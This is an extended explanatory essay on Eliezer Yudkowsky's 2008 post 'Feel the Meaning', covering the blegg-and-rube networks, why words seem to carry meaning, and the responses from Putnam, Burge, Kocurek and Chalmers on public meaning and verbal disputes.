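# "Feel the Meaning": Yudkowsky on why words seem to carry meaning in themselves

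## What the post argues and the examples it uses

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Feel the Meaning* (2008) is a blog post about why people argue over definitions as if they were arguing over facts. Its main example is the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. An invented character, Albert, says yes, because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air. His opponent, Barry, says no, because he means the experience of hearing. They agree on everything that happens in the forest, including that the trunk hits the ground, the air vibrates, and nobody is there to listen. Yudkowsky remarks in *Disputing Definitions*, a post published the day before, that they still don't feel that they agree.

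Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and errors in human reasoning. He published the post in February 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about bias in human judgement, as the twelfth of the 28 pieces in his series *A Human's Guide to Words*. It borrows its characters and ideas from four posts of the preceding days and is hard to follow without them. In one of them, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky accepts the usual view that Albert and Barry are really disagreeing about the definition of "sound", then asks what sort of mind would get into such an argument. Part of his answer concerns categories, and *Feel the Meaning* builds on it to supply the other part, which concerns words.

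### Bleggs, rubes and two networks

The categories come from a made-up factory in *Disguised Queries*. A new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, and Susan, the senior sorter, explains that blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". Bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, and they glow faintly in the dark. Rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent, and hardly any of them glow. The factory sorts them because bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, and both metals are useful to industry.

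About 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, but the other 2% contain palladium. Suppose the worker scans a blue furred egg and finds palladium. The egg goes in the rube bin, but it will probably still glow when the lights go off, because palladium eggs glow about as often as the others. A worker who asks "Is it a blegg?" may therefore want to know which bin to use or whether the egg will glow, and Yudkowsky holds that someone with no such question in mind has no reason to care about the answer.

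People go on asking anyway. To explain why, Yudkowsky compares two simple networks from *Neural Categories* that could do the sorting. Both have one unit for each of five features: colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior (which metal the object contains). A unit takes a positive value for the blegg-like version of its feature and a negative value for the rube-like version, and activation passes along the links between units.

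Network 1 links every feature to every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 links for N features, or 10 links for five. A link grows stronger when its two features often occur together (Hebb's rule). If the worker meets a furred, egg-shaped object that is reddish purple, activation spreads back and forth through the network until it settles on a prediction that the object glows and contains vanadium. The category "blegg" exists only as a state that the whole network tends to settle into, and no single unit stands for it.

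Network 2 adds a sixth unit, the central unit, which stands for the category itself. Each feature links only to the central unit, so five features need 5 links. A hundred features would need 100, compared with 4,950 in Network 1. Activation runs from the observed features to the central unit, then out to the unobserved ones. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection would favour something like this, because neurons are slow (he puts them at 20 firings a second) and an animal facing something big and striped cannot wait for Network 1 to stop oscillating. Network 1 can also count the same evidence twice, because a guess that the object glows strengthens the guess that it contains vanadium, which in turn strengthens the guess that it glows. But Network 2's simpler design loses some information. It cannot easily record that red objects never glow even when they resemble bleggs in most other ways, because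 colour can affect luminance only through the central unit.

Once the worker has observed all five features, every unit in Network 1 has its value, but Network 2 still has a central unit that no observation has set directly. Yudkowsky proposes that a person whose brain works roughly like Network 2 will know every feature of the object and still feel that it is an open question whether the object is really a blegg. To that person, the question seems to be about the object rather than about a unit in their own head. Yudkowsky finds the same kind of question in the tree dispute and in the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, which continued among people who already knew its orbit, shape and mass.

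This explanation is loose, because once the links have their strengths, the five observed features do determine what the central unit does. Nobody wonders what an ordinary blue egg full of vanadium is. The question feels open mainly when the features push the central unit in opposite directions, as with the palladium egg. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he describes the argument over Pluto as one about how the central unit "ought to be wired up". A reader commenting on *Neural Categories* raised a different doubt: features usually cluster because a common cause produced them, so "is it really a blegg?" could be a sensible question about which of two processes made the object. If so, the worker is asking a factual question and has not yet observed everything that matters. The feeling that a question remains is a mistake only in someone who also knows the object's origin.

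### From the category to the word

*Feel the Meaning* opens with a friend who says, "Oh, look, a butterfly." The sound vibrates the listener's eardrum, the cochlea and auditory nerves turn it into nerve impulses, and the auditory cortex picks out phonemes and words and reconstructs the syntax. Within about a second the listener is looking where the friend points, expecting a butterfly, and would be surprised to see a wolf. Yudkowsky is only half joking when he calls this telepathy, since a thought in one head has produced a similar thought in another. The listener notices none of these stages because, in Yudkowsky's account, the brain hides them or never represents them.

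Yudkowsky uses the example of a tiger to explain why words seem to carry meaning in themselves. Imagine someone who hears "Yikes! A tiger!" and begins to reason that fellow tribe members associate these syllables with a concept much like their own concept of a tiger, and tend to utter them when they see something that fits it. The tiger would reach this person before they finished reasoning. Yudkowsky treats this as a constraint on the design of the mind, which should have no extra steps between recognising the syllables and activating the concept. In the factory example, a direct link runs from the unit that recognises the syllable "blegg" to the central unit. The link also works for speaking. When the worker sees a blue egg, the central unit fires and the worker shouts "Blegg!" to Susan.

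As a result, Yudkowsky says, the label (the sound or written form of the word) and the concept feel "very nearly identified", so the meaning seems to belong to the word. He classes this as a case of the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's name for mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world. He observes that even a newcomer who has never heard the word "blegg" will wonder what it means, not which mental category Susan connects with the sound. Replying to a reader in the comments on *Feel the Meaning*, he wrote more bluntly that words do not have meanings. He said that labels are associated with concepts, and that a concept is a pattern in a brain that can, among other things, test whether something belongs to a category.

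This error is easy to confuse with the leftover question about the egg, but Yudkowsky lists the two separately in *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, his list of the series' lessons. The question about the egg involves a mistake about the object, because a person feels that the egg really is or is not a blegg, over and above its features, while feeling that "blegg" has a meaning in itself is a mistake about the word. Either can occur without the other. An animal without language, if it had a central unit, might hesitate over an odd object with no word to be mistaken about. Many people also assume that "tiger" simply means tiger without ever having met an animal that might or might not be one.

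Both errors turn up in four lines, written to look like computer code, in which Yudkowsky contrasts what Barry feels with something nearer the truth. Barry feels that:

```
sound.meaning == auditory experiences
forest.sound == false
```

The dot picks out a property of a thing, and the double equals sign says that two values are the same. So `sound.meaning == auditory experiences` asserts that the word "sound" has a meaning in the way an apple has a colour, and that this meaning is auditory experience. The line `forest.sound == false` asserts that containing a sound is a property a forest has or lacks, and that this forest lacks it. No mind appears in either line. Yudkowsky's replacement puts one in:

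```
myBrain.FindConcept("sound") == concept_AuditoryExperience
concept_AuditoryExperience.match(forest) == false
```

The `FindConcept` line means only that Barry's brain, given the label "sound", comes up with the concept of auditory experience. The `match` line means that the events in the forest do not fit that concept.

Barry reaches "false" either way, so his beliefs about the forest stay the same, but his position towards Albert changes. If Albert holds that `sound.meaning` is acoustic vibrations, he contradicts Barry, and at most one of them can be right about the word. If each man instead refers to `myBrain`, Albert's brain comes up with a different concept from Barry's, the forest fits Albert's concept, and both men can be right.

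### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not number his premises. Set out in order, they come to something like this:

1. Between hearing a word and understanding it, the brain does a great deal of work that the listener does not notice.
2. Doing this work quickly helped our ancestors to survive, and stopping to reflect on it would have harmed them.
3. So human brains link labels to concepts quickly, in both directions, and do not represent the link as a link.
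4. When a mental process is fast and unnoticed, its result seems to be a feature of the thing perceived, as redness seems to be in the apple.
5. So the concept that a label brings to mind seems to be a property of the label, namely its meaning.
6. Two people may connect the same label with different concepts, and each will then feel that the word has the meaning his own brain supplies.
7. If the meaning is a property of the word, they cannot both be right, and their dispute feels like a dispute over whether the sky is blue or green.
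8. The feeling therefore fuels disputes over definitions, and the parties may notice nothing amiss until they try to name an experiment that would settle the matter.

Premises 2 and 3 rest on the tiger example, a plausible story about what evolution would have favoured. It supports a bit less than Yudkowsky takes from it, because selection for speed favours a quick link between word and meaning, and a quick link can still have many steps.

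The post's only support for premise 4 is a comparison with redness, which feels so natural that readers worry about the premise less than they should.

*Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled and should be replaced by the one that follows.*

The argument depends most on premise 4, which the post supports only with the comparison to redness. A reader's comment on *Feel the Meaning* lends it a little support, though the reader meant it as an objection. The reader, who was learning Japanese, reported having to work out consciously how a word such as "omiyage" (roughly, a gift brought back from a trip) fits into Japanese life. Once the reader did so, the sense that the word carried its own meaning disappeared. This is only one report, but it is what one would expect if the feeling depends on a fast and unnoticed link. Premise 8 is only that the feeling about the word keeps the quarrel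 going, whatever started it. Yudkowsky allows in *Disputing Definitions* that Barry might have taken his side from some ulterior motive, or from a reflex of doubting whatever Albert said.

### How much depends on the network

The networks are the part of the account most open to challenge. Yudkowsky says in *Neural Categories* that neither is biologically realistic, and only that the brain is probably closer to Network 2. In *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong* he calls the central unit metaphorical. A later commenter on *Neural Categories* argues instead that the cortex is more like a Network 1 with few links, in which thinking of the word "blegg" is one more activity that can set off others. The commenter relies mostly on secondary accounts of work by people such as the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins.

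The current form of Hawkins's theory only partly supports the commenter. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes a cortex made up of small columns, each about half a millimetre across. Each column learns models of objects, many columns model the same object, and long-range links help them reach a consensus, so there is no single blegg unit. But according to the paper, one layer of cells inside each column pools the features sensed at different locations and holds a stable representation of the whole object. That layer looks much like Network 2's central unit, in many copies.

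Other work supports a central hub more strongly. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026), in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, discuss simulations that compared seven network designs with equal numbers of units and links. Each network had to learn to connect the features of objects across three artificial senses. The best design had a single hub joining all the senses, with a few shortcut links between the hub and the sensory units. Separate connections between the senses, the closest equivalent to Network 1, could not form concepts that spanned them. Jackson and colleagues also cite semantic dementia, in which the front parts of both temporal lobes waste away. Patients lose both the ability to name an orange and the knowledge that one peels it before eating. However, the hub they describe is a region that serves all concepts, which is quite different from having one unit per concept.

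Recordings from single neurons bear more directly on the link between label and concept. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites an experiment by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who found a neuron in one patient's hippocampus that fired at three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and at her name, written or spoken. It also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 17 epilepsy patients and found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures they showed. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name, so label and picture activate some of the same cells, but only a minority. The route is also not literally direct. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that such cells take about 300 milliseconds to fire, which leaves time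 for a good deal of processing that nobody notices.

The argument about words can hold under any of these outcomes, because it depends on a fast, unnoticed link from label to concept. The concept could be one unit, a pattern across a region or a loose web of features. If Network 1 had an extra unit for the syllable "blegg", linked to all five features, hearing the word would call up blue, egg-shaped and furred together, and the meaning could still seem to be in the word. The commenter who rejected Network 2 also thought the lesson still held.

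The error about the object depends more on the wiring, because the central unit left a question open. But the added unit for "blegg" is also a centre linked to every feature, so it could leave a question open in the same way. In a brain like that, the word would cause both errors, and the animal without language would make neither.

There is behavioural evidence for the link itself. *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* describes a standard experiment in which people hear a cue and then say whether a picture matches it. Based on results of this kind, researchers have proposed that the word "dog" prepares people to see a dog more efficiently than a bark does, even when the two cues are equally familiar. This is close to the post's butterfly example.

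It is less clear whether the link produces the feeling. *An explanatory heuristic gives rise to the belief* (2015) reports six studies, with 1,062 children and adults, on the belief that words "fit" the things they name. It traces that belief to the shortcuts people use when they explain things. The belief differs slightly from the feeling that a word has a meaning in itself, but the two are similar enough for the studies to suggest an alternative to premise 5. The feeling may come more from how people explain words than from how quickly they understand them.

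## Whether meaning belongs to words, speakers or communities

The feeling that a word carries its own meaning could be correct, whatever produces it. Yudkowsky calls it an error, and he could mean any of three claims. The weakest is that labels are arbitrary, in that nothing in the sound "tiger" ties it to tigers. A stronger claim is that labels depend on their users, so "tiger" would mean nothing if nobody had ever used it. The strongest is that meaning is private. On that view, a word's meaning is the concept it brings to mind in an individual brain, so Albert and Barry mean different things by "sound".

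Hardly anyone denies that labels are arbitrary. One commenter on *Feel the Meaning* thought the whole lesson simple, since a monkey would be the same creature if people called it a "garp". But someone who insists that "decimate" really means killing one in ten knows that the Romans could have picked other sounds, and still thinks the word keeps its original meaning however later speakers use it. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that a label's meaning depends on its users. If it does, Albert and Barry have no fact about the meaning of "sound" to discover beyond facts about people.

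The post also asserts, without argument, that meaning is private. It does so in the lines of code that begin with `myBrain`, which Yudkowsky calls closer to what is really going on. He goes further in a reply to Yelsgib, the reader who was learning Japanese. Yelsgib had suggested that the "feeling of meaning" might be nothing more than the feeling of using a word. Yudkowsky answered that words have no meanings, that labels "associate to concepts" instead, and that "feels that" can be read as "falsely believes that". Strictly speaking, this replaces meaning with concepts. Both views have the same result for the tree dispute, because neither man can be wrong about the word "sound" as long as he reports his own concept correctly.

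This conclusion is hasty, because words could have meanings in the way that a banknote has value. A banknote has value only because people accept it, but a tourist can still be mistaken about what it is worth.

### Jaynes's fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the feeling an error because he sees it as a case of the mind projection fallacy, an idea Jaynes arrived at through physics and probability. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) recalls that certain arguments had bothered him for forty years before he saw, in late 1987, that they all made the same mistake. As an undergraduate, he had been taught that two particles behave differently because people cannot tell them apart, as if human ignorance could affect them. He describes two forms of the mistake. People may take the creations of their own imagination for real properties of nature, as when they invented gods of the weather and the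 sea, or they may take their own ignorance for indecision on nature's part, which is his complaint against the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory.

*Clearing Up Mysteries* (Jaynes, 1989) illustrates this with sugar dissolved in water, which spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is thin. Yet the water hits each sugar molecule about equally from all directions, so the forces alone give it an average velocity of zero. To explain the flow, Jaynes asks where the molecule probably was a moment ago. More sugar lay on the concentrated side, so the molecule more probably came from there, and Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) yields the correct formula for the flow. The probability describes what a physicist should infer and does not push the molecule. People who think of probabilities as physical things object to changing one merely because they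 have learned something.

Jaynes also connected the fallacy to language. In *Plausible reasoning*, a chapter of his textbook on probability, he contrasts "The room is noisy", which he takes to express only the speaker's perception, with "There is noise in the room", which asserts that something exists. He thinks English constantly makes reports of perception look like claims about what exists. This is very close to the tree dispute, but Jaynes worries that careless wording leads people into mistakes about rooms and particles, while Yudkowsky extends the fallacy to mistakes about the words themselves. In a later essay, *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky also applies it to attractiveness, recalling pictures of an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that her attractiveness was a property of the woman, which any creature would notice.

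Words differ from particles in a way that matters when Jaynes's fallacy is extended to them. Particles behave as they do whatever physicists believe, but if all English speakers came to use "sound" only for vibrations, the word would mean vibrations. The fallacy therefore counts against the idea that meaning is built into a word, like the mass of a particle, but doesn't settle whether meaning could be a fact about a community.

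### Sources, precursors and the charge of reinvention

The post names only Jaynes as a source. For the series as a whole, *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) lists the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James, along with Alfred Korzybski and S. I. Hayakawa. Korzybski founded general semantics, a movement that warned against confusing words with things, and Hayakawa popularised it.

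Other works only anticipate the post. In Plato's *Cratylus*, the speakers debate whether names are correct by nature or by convention. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), drew a triangle of symbol, thought and thing, in which the symbol is connected to the thing only through someone's thought. The closest precursor is John Locke, who made the post's main argument in the seventeenth century, without the neurons. He argued that words stand for the ideas of the person who uses them, and that if sounds had a natural connection with ideas, all people would speak one language. He added that long use makes words call up ideas so readily that people assume the two are naturally connected.

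The complaint that LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, "badly reinvented" analytic philosophy has some merit. Some of the critics Reason quotes dismiss all of Yudkowsky's work. More moderate ones credit him with a contribution to decision theory but regard *A Human's Guide to Words* as entirely reinvention. In 2020 Reason offered bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy, but gave up on a full survey because it was too large a task. Reason thinks that Yudkowsky openly cites many of his inspirations, that academic philosophy reached similar conclusions earlier by a different route, and that whether he improved on his sources is largely a matter of taste. Reason also argues that critics who fault Yudkowsky for repeating the pragmatists should fault many leading philosophers for the same reason.

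Reason also interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher of science who read LessWrong as a graduate student. He rated its early discussions somewhere between high-level amateur and low-level professional philosophy, with their own style but no theses that academics would find alien. This assessment doesn't address who had the ideas first. Livengood mostly likes Korzybski's comparison of words to a map and the world to a territory, but he thinks it is limited in cases like money, where making the map also makes the thing it describes.

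If Locke already had most of the argument, the post's own contribution is its explanation of why a brain would be built to make this mistake. Neglecting later philosophy weakens the post more than its lack of novelty does. By 2008 philosophers had known of two arguments against private meaning for about thirty years, and Yudkowsky answers neither in the post.

### Water, elms and arthritis

Both arguments concern a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. According to Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and reference* (1973), the traditional theory assumes that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the extension. Putnam argued that nothing can satisfy both assumptions, and explained why at length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

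Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks, tastes and quenches thirst just like water, but it is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two apart. Putnam supposes that Oscar, an English speaker of that time, and his counterpart on Twin Earth match in every thought and feeling. He holds that Oscar's word "water" was true of H₂O and his counterpart's of XYZ. If so, nothing in Oscar's mind determined what his word was true of.

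Putnam argues that chemists did not narrow the meaning of "water", because the word never covered both liquids. People explain the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water", meaning that something counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around them call by that name. If the glass turns out to hold gin, they take the explanation back. What makes two samples the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a very long time to answer. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, even though chemists could not yet correct the mistake.

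Putnam also gave an example that needs no invented planet. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" was true only of elms, because other people could tell the difference. He supposed that every community divides its labour like this, with a few speakers knowing how to recognise certain things and the rest relying on them. Yudkowsky's code does not account for this reliance. In the code, Putnam's brain would find the same concept for "elm" as for "beech", and that concept would match every tree of either kind. This implies that he could never be wrong in calling a beech an elm, though he plainly could be.

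Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the argument from words to thoughts, with an example that doesn't depend on hidden chemistry. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history up to that appointment, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatic ailments as well. There he uses the word correctly. Burge concludes that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all, since neither he nor the people around him mean arthritis by that word, and he has no other word for it. His beliefs differ between the two cases, though the only relevant difference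 is in how other people speak.

Some philosophers, including McKinsey, question whether the case really shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on the community. A defender of private meaning could also say that the patient has his own concept, which covers thighs, so he was right all along. But this makes it hard to explain why he defers to his doctor, because if he had simply used the word differently, he would have learned only how the doctor uses it and nothing about his leg.

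Philosophers also disagree about how to word the conclusion. Putnam's slogan was that meanings "just ain't in the head". The reviewer of Burge's collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this misleading, and says that meanings are in the head but that the outside world partly determines which meanings they are. On either wording, a complete wiring diagram of a speaker's brain would not be enough to tell what their words mean.

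None of this shows that "sound" has the kind of meaning Albert feels it has. The chemistry of the lakes affects what "water" means only because people pointed at the lakes and used the word. Without speakers, "water" would be true of nothing on either planet, so labels still depend on their users. Like Yudkowsky, Putnam rejected the idea that meanings exist by themselves. In a short comment on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's paper *Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem* (1982), he says that it is "just a mistake" to think of meanings as mental or platonic entities.

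If words had private meanings, too many disagreements would also disappear. An article in the New Statesman gives the example of a hairless cat running past. One person says that it is a cat, and another, whose concept of a cat includes hair, says that it isn't. If each person's concept fixed the meaning of "cat", they would not be disagreeing and both would be right. Yudkowsky says this of Albert and Barry, and it is believable in their case because English has two established senses of "sound". A commenter on the post pointed out that Webster's dictionary lists both. Yudkowsky's verdict on the tree therefore depends more on this fact about English than on how the two men's brains are wired. If they had been arguing about whether someone can have arthritis in the thigh, one of them would have been wrong.

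### What Greta means by "grass"

An example from Alexander Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* shows what the post gets right and what it leaves out. Greta is learning English and believes that "grass" means snow. She says, "Grass is white." The public meaning of her words, which is what they mean in the community's language regardless of her beliefs, is that grass is white. Her speaker meaning, or what she herself means, is harder to state. She is trying to say that snow is white, which Kocurek calls her internal speaker meaning. But she also intends to use "grass" the way English speakers do, and by that intention she has said that grass is white, which he calls her external speaker meaning.

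`FindConcept("grass")` would find Greta's concept of snow, so the code captures her internal speaker meaning. That is the right meaning to use for working out what she expects to see out of the window. But nothing in the code marks her use of the word as a mistake, although she would call it one herself once somebody told her. Burge's patient would also accept correction, as would most people about most words.

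The newcomer wonders what "blegg" means, not what Susan means by it. Yudkowsky presents this as a symptom of the illusion that words carry meaning in themselves, but the newcomer may be asking the better question. If Susan had misunderstood the word, the newcomer would want to learn the factory's usage rather than hers.

Kocurek compares extracting a word's public meaning from the habits of many speakers to extracting a group's preferences from those of its members. There may be several ways to extract public meaning, with no uniquely correct one. Speakers can also opt out of public meaning and use a word in their own way, and Kocurek builds this possibility into his account of verbal disputes.

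Elsewhere in the series, Yudkowsky comes close to accepting public meaning. He describes agreement on language as a public good, something people maintain together because it helps them all. Everyone gains from using the same word for sound, whether that word is "sound" or the Japanese "oto". Dictionary editors record this agreement and have no authority to impose it. He makes an exception for bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association, whose members negotiate their technical definitions and vote on them. People can manage without the agreement, but it takes more effort. If Barry knows that a friend says "walking-stick" for sound, he can work out what the friend means by a question about the walking-stick of a bowling ball hitting the floor.

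Yudkowsky also limits the authority of this agreement. If everyone believed that fire was the release of phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), the dictionary would define "fire" that way, and the definition would be wrong. Putnam could have used the same example, because in it "fire" applies to actual fires even though every speaker has a false idea of them. The example is hard to reconcile with the reply to Yelsgib. Yudkowsky and Putnam still differ on what makes communication work. Yudkowsky thinks it works best when speakers attach nearly identical concepts to a word, while Putnam thinks he and a botanist can discuss elms with very different concepts, as long as he defers to the botanist.

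### Whether people share their concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how far people's concepts match. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave half of them ten animals and the other half ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more like it. Participants judged all 36 pairs of the other nine items twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

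People gave the same answer the second time on 88% of pairs, so they were not guessing. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers into clusters, using a statistical model that adds a cluster only when the improved fit justifies the added complexity. With about 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people were in the same cluster ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", yielded similar numbers of clusters.

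Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. This figure is hard to interpret, though the clusters do not depend on it. When a question has only two possible answers, two random people will match at least about half the time, so 33% cannot simply be the share of answers that matched.

Participants' guesses about how many people agreed with them matter more for Yudkowsky's argument. They guessed about two thirds whatever the true figure was, except on questions where agreement was very high, where they guessed higher. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. This is what one would expect if Albert and Barry each assumed that everyone shared his concept.

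But the study measures something looser than meaning. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. Marti and colleagues describe variants of word meanings, but in Kocurek's terms they found variation in what people associate with a word, which is compatible with "finch" having a single public meaning.

In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) later asked whether such variation comes only from borderline cases. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and another 684 people rate 1,028 of the faces for six emotions. The raters disagreed more over whether the ambiguous faces looked positive or negative. But their ratings of how "happy" a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones,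 even after the researchers corrected for differences in how people used the scale. So people can also differ over a word in its clearest cases. The researchers did not ask participants how many others would agree with them, so the study does not test the overconfidence that Marti and colleagues found.

Research on children concerns a different belief, that names are not arbitrary. In the 1920s the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether the sun could have been called "moon", and many of the younger ones said it could not. Albert and Barry would readily agree that names are arbitrary. The adults in the finch experiment need not have held any view about where meaning resides. Marti and colleagues connect their result with the false consensus effect, the general tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinions and habits. People who overestimate how many others like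 their favourite food are not projecting anything onto a word. To show that words contribute to the effect, researchers would have to find that people overestimate agreement more about meanings than about matters of taste. Marti and colleagues did not make that comparison.

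## When a dispute is only about words

Greta was wrong about "grass", and if English had only one sense of "sound", either Albert or Barry would be wrong about that word too, but their quarrel would still not be about the forest. The philosopher David Chalmers's definition in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) explains why. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when people disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and their dispute arises entirely because of that disagreement.

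He begins with a story from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel faces him through the trunk the whole way. James said that once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

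Chalmers thinks a dispute can be verbal even when both people mean the same thing by the sentence they disagree about. Suppose both speakers intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community gives it a single meaning. They then mean the same thing by it, and one of them is wrong. But they still agree about every step the man and the squirrel took, and they differ only because one of them has misunderstood a phrase, so the dispute is verbal. Yudkowsky could therefore accept everything Putnam and Burge argued about public meaning and still hold that the tree dispute is about a word. He would have to give up only the idea that both sides in such a dispute are always right.

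Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If they disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, the same words express a factual dispute. People can have a verbal dispute without holding rival definitions. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still calls them fish, disagreeing with the biologist Linnaeus, though perhaps neither could define "fish". For a dispute to be verbal, a disagreement about meaning must explain it, not merely cause it. If two people fall out over a word and then contradict each other about everything from spite, their later disputes are not verbal.

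### The course of the quarrel

*Disputing Definitions* shows how Albert and Barry's argument about a falling tree becomes an argument about the word "sound". Albert begins by saying that every falling tree he has listened to made a sound, and that he doesn't believe the world changes when he isn't looking. Barry asks how it can be a sound if no one hears it. Albert describes the roots snapping and the vibrations spreading, and asks whether Barry thinks an empty forest violates the conservation of energy. They insult each other, and then each claims to be right "by definition". Albert points out that a computer can record a "sound file" with nobody around. This is evidence about the word, not about trees, but neither man notices that the subject has changed. Barry fetches Merriam-Webster, where each finds a sense that suits him. Finally, Albert accuses Barry of making up his own definition,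 and Barry asks who put Albert in charge of common usage.

The feeling that "sound" has a meaning of its own comes late in the dispute. In *Feel the Meaning*, Yudkowsky says that the men's conflicting intuitions fuel their argument over the word, which starts after they have traded insults. He has other explanations for the earlier disagreement. Barry may have a different intuition about what a sound is, but he may also have a motive for rejecting Albert's conclusion. Or he may be a reflexive sceptic, who finds a counterargument to whatever he hears and accepts it without checking it for flaws. In that case, Barry argues himself into an intuition he did not have a minute before. After the insults, neither man can back down without losing face.

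These causes affect what kind of dispute it is. If Barry had a motive for rejecting Albert's conclusion and chose a definition afterwards to defend himself, the dispute explains the disagreement about "sound", not the other way round. Chalmers allows that this may sometimes happen, and he offers a rougher test, which asks whether the parties, if they were reasonable, would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word. A reasonable Barry would, but a Barry with a motive would find another objection whatever was done about the word.

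Yudkowsky's story suggests that the feeling is not enough to start a quarrel. He imagines going back fifteen minutes to ask Albert and Barry whether "sound" should mean vibrations, experiences or both together. Albert says that any definition will do if one uses it consistently, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. If each already felt strongly that the word had a true meaning, they would be unlikely to leave it to a coin. The feeling isn't necessary for a quarrel either. Kocurek imagines two gods, Yahya and Nadia, who know everything about Pluto and about how English speakers use the word "planet". They can still argue over whether Pluto is a planet, because each has decided to use the word differently. The feeling is most useful for explaining why ordinary people don't notice that they have started arguing about a word.

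A direct test would show people a mixture of verbal and factual disputes and ask them which were which. The nearest evidence comes from Marti and colleagues, who found that people were overconfident when they guessed how many others agreed with them. People who assume that others agree with them have little reason to suspect a difference in meaning, so they might overlook verbal disputes even if words did not seem to carry meanings in themselves.

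### Two new words, or none

Yudkowsky, as the time traveller, suggests that each man coin a word for what he used to call "sound". Albert's is "alberzle" and Barry's is "bargulum". When the question about the tree comes up again, Barry can answer that it makes an alberzle but not a bargulum and ask for the next question, without either man having to back down. Yudkowsky thinks this would end a substantial fraction of disputes over categories, but not all.

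The first reader to comment on *Feel the Meaning* thought a dictionary could settle the dispute. It lists both senses of "sound", so Albert can test for pressure waves, Barry can test whether any people or animals nearby heard anything, and they can compare results. The reader is right that the men need no more information. But in Yudkowsky's version they have read the dictionary and still quarrel, because neither will give up the word. Kocurek distinguishes disputes that rest on a misunderstanding, as when one person uses "bank" for a river bank and the other thinks of money, from disputes between people who know that they use a word differently. The tree dispute starts as a misunderstanding that a dictionary can clear up, but becomes a dispute of the second kind, which a dictionary can't resolve.

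Yudkowsky's better-known remedy comes from *Taboo Your Words*, posted later that month and named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or five related words. The two sides in a dispute stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and each describes what it expects to observe or the mechanism it thinks is involved. Albert says the tree generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry says it generates no auditory experiences. If "acoustic vibrations" causes trouble, they ban that too and talk about pressure waves in a material medium. If "wave" causes trouble, they write down the wave equation.

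Tabooing can also expose a disagreement that a shared word had hidden. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates "human", even though only one of them expects him to die after drinking hemlock. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a replacement such as "alberzle" for this purpose, because people can use a new word as thoughtlessly as the old one.

Chalmers proposes a similar procedure, the method of elimination, with a test for what counts as a result:

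1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties disagree about, where the disagreement is not verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, unless they have run out of words to state it in.

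Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling the new one either way would lead reasonable people to settle the old one the same way.

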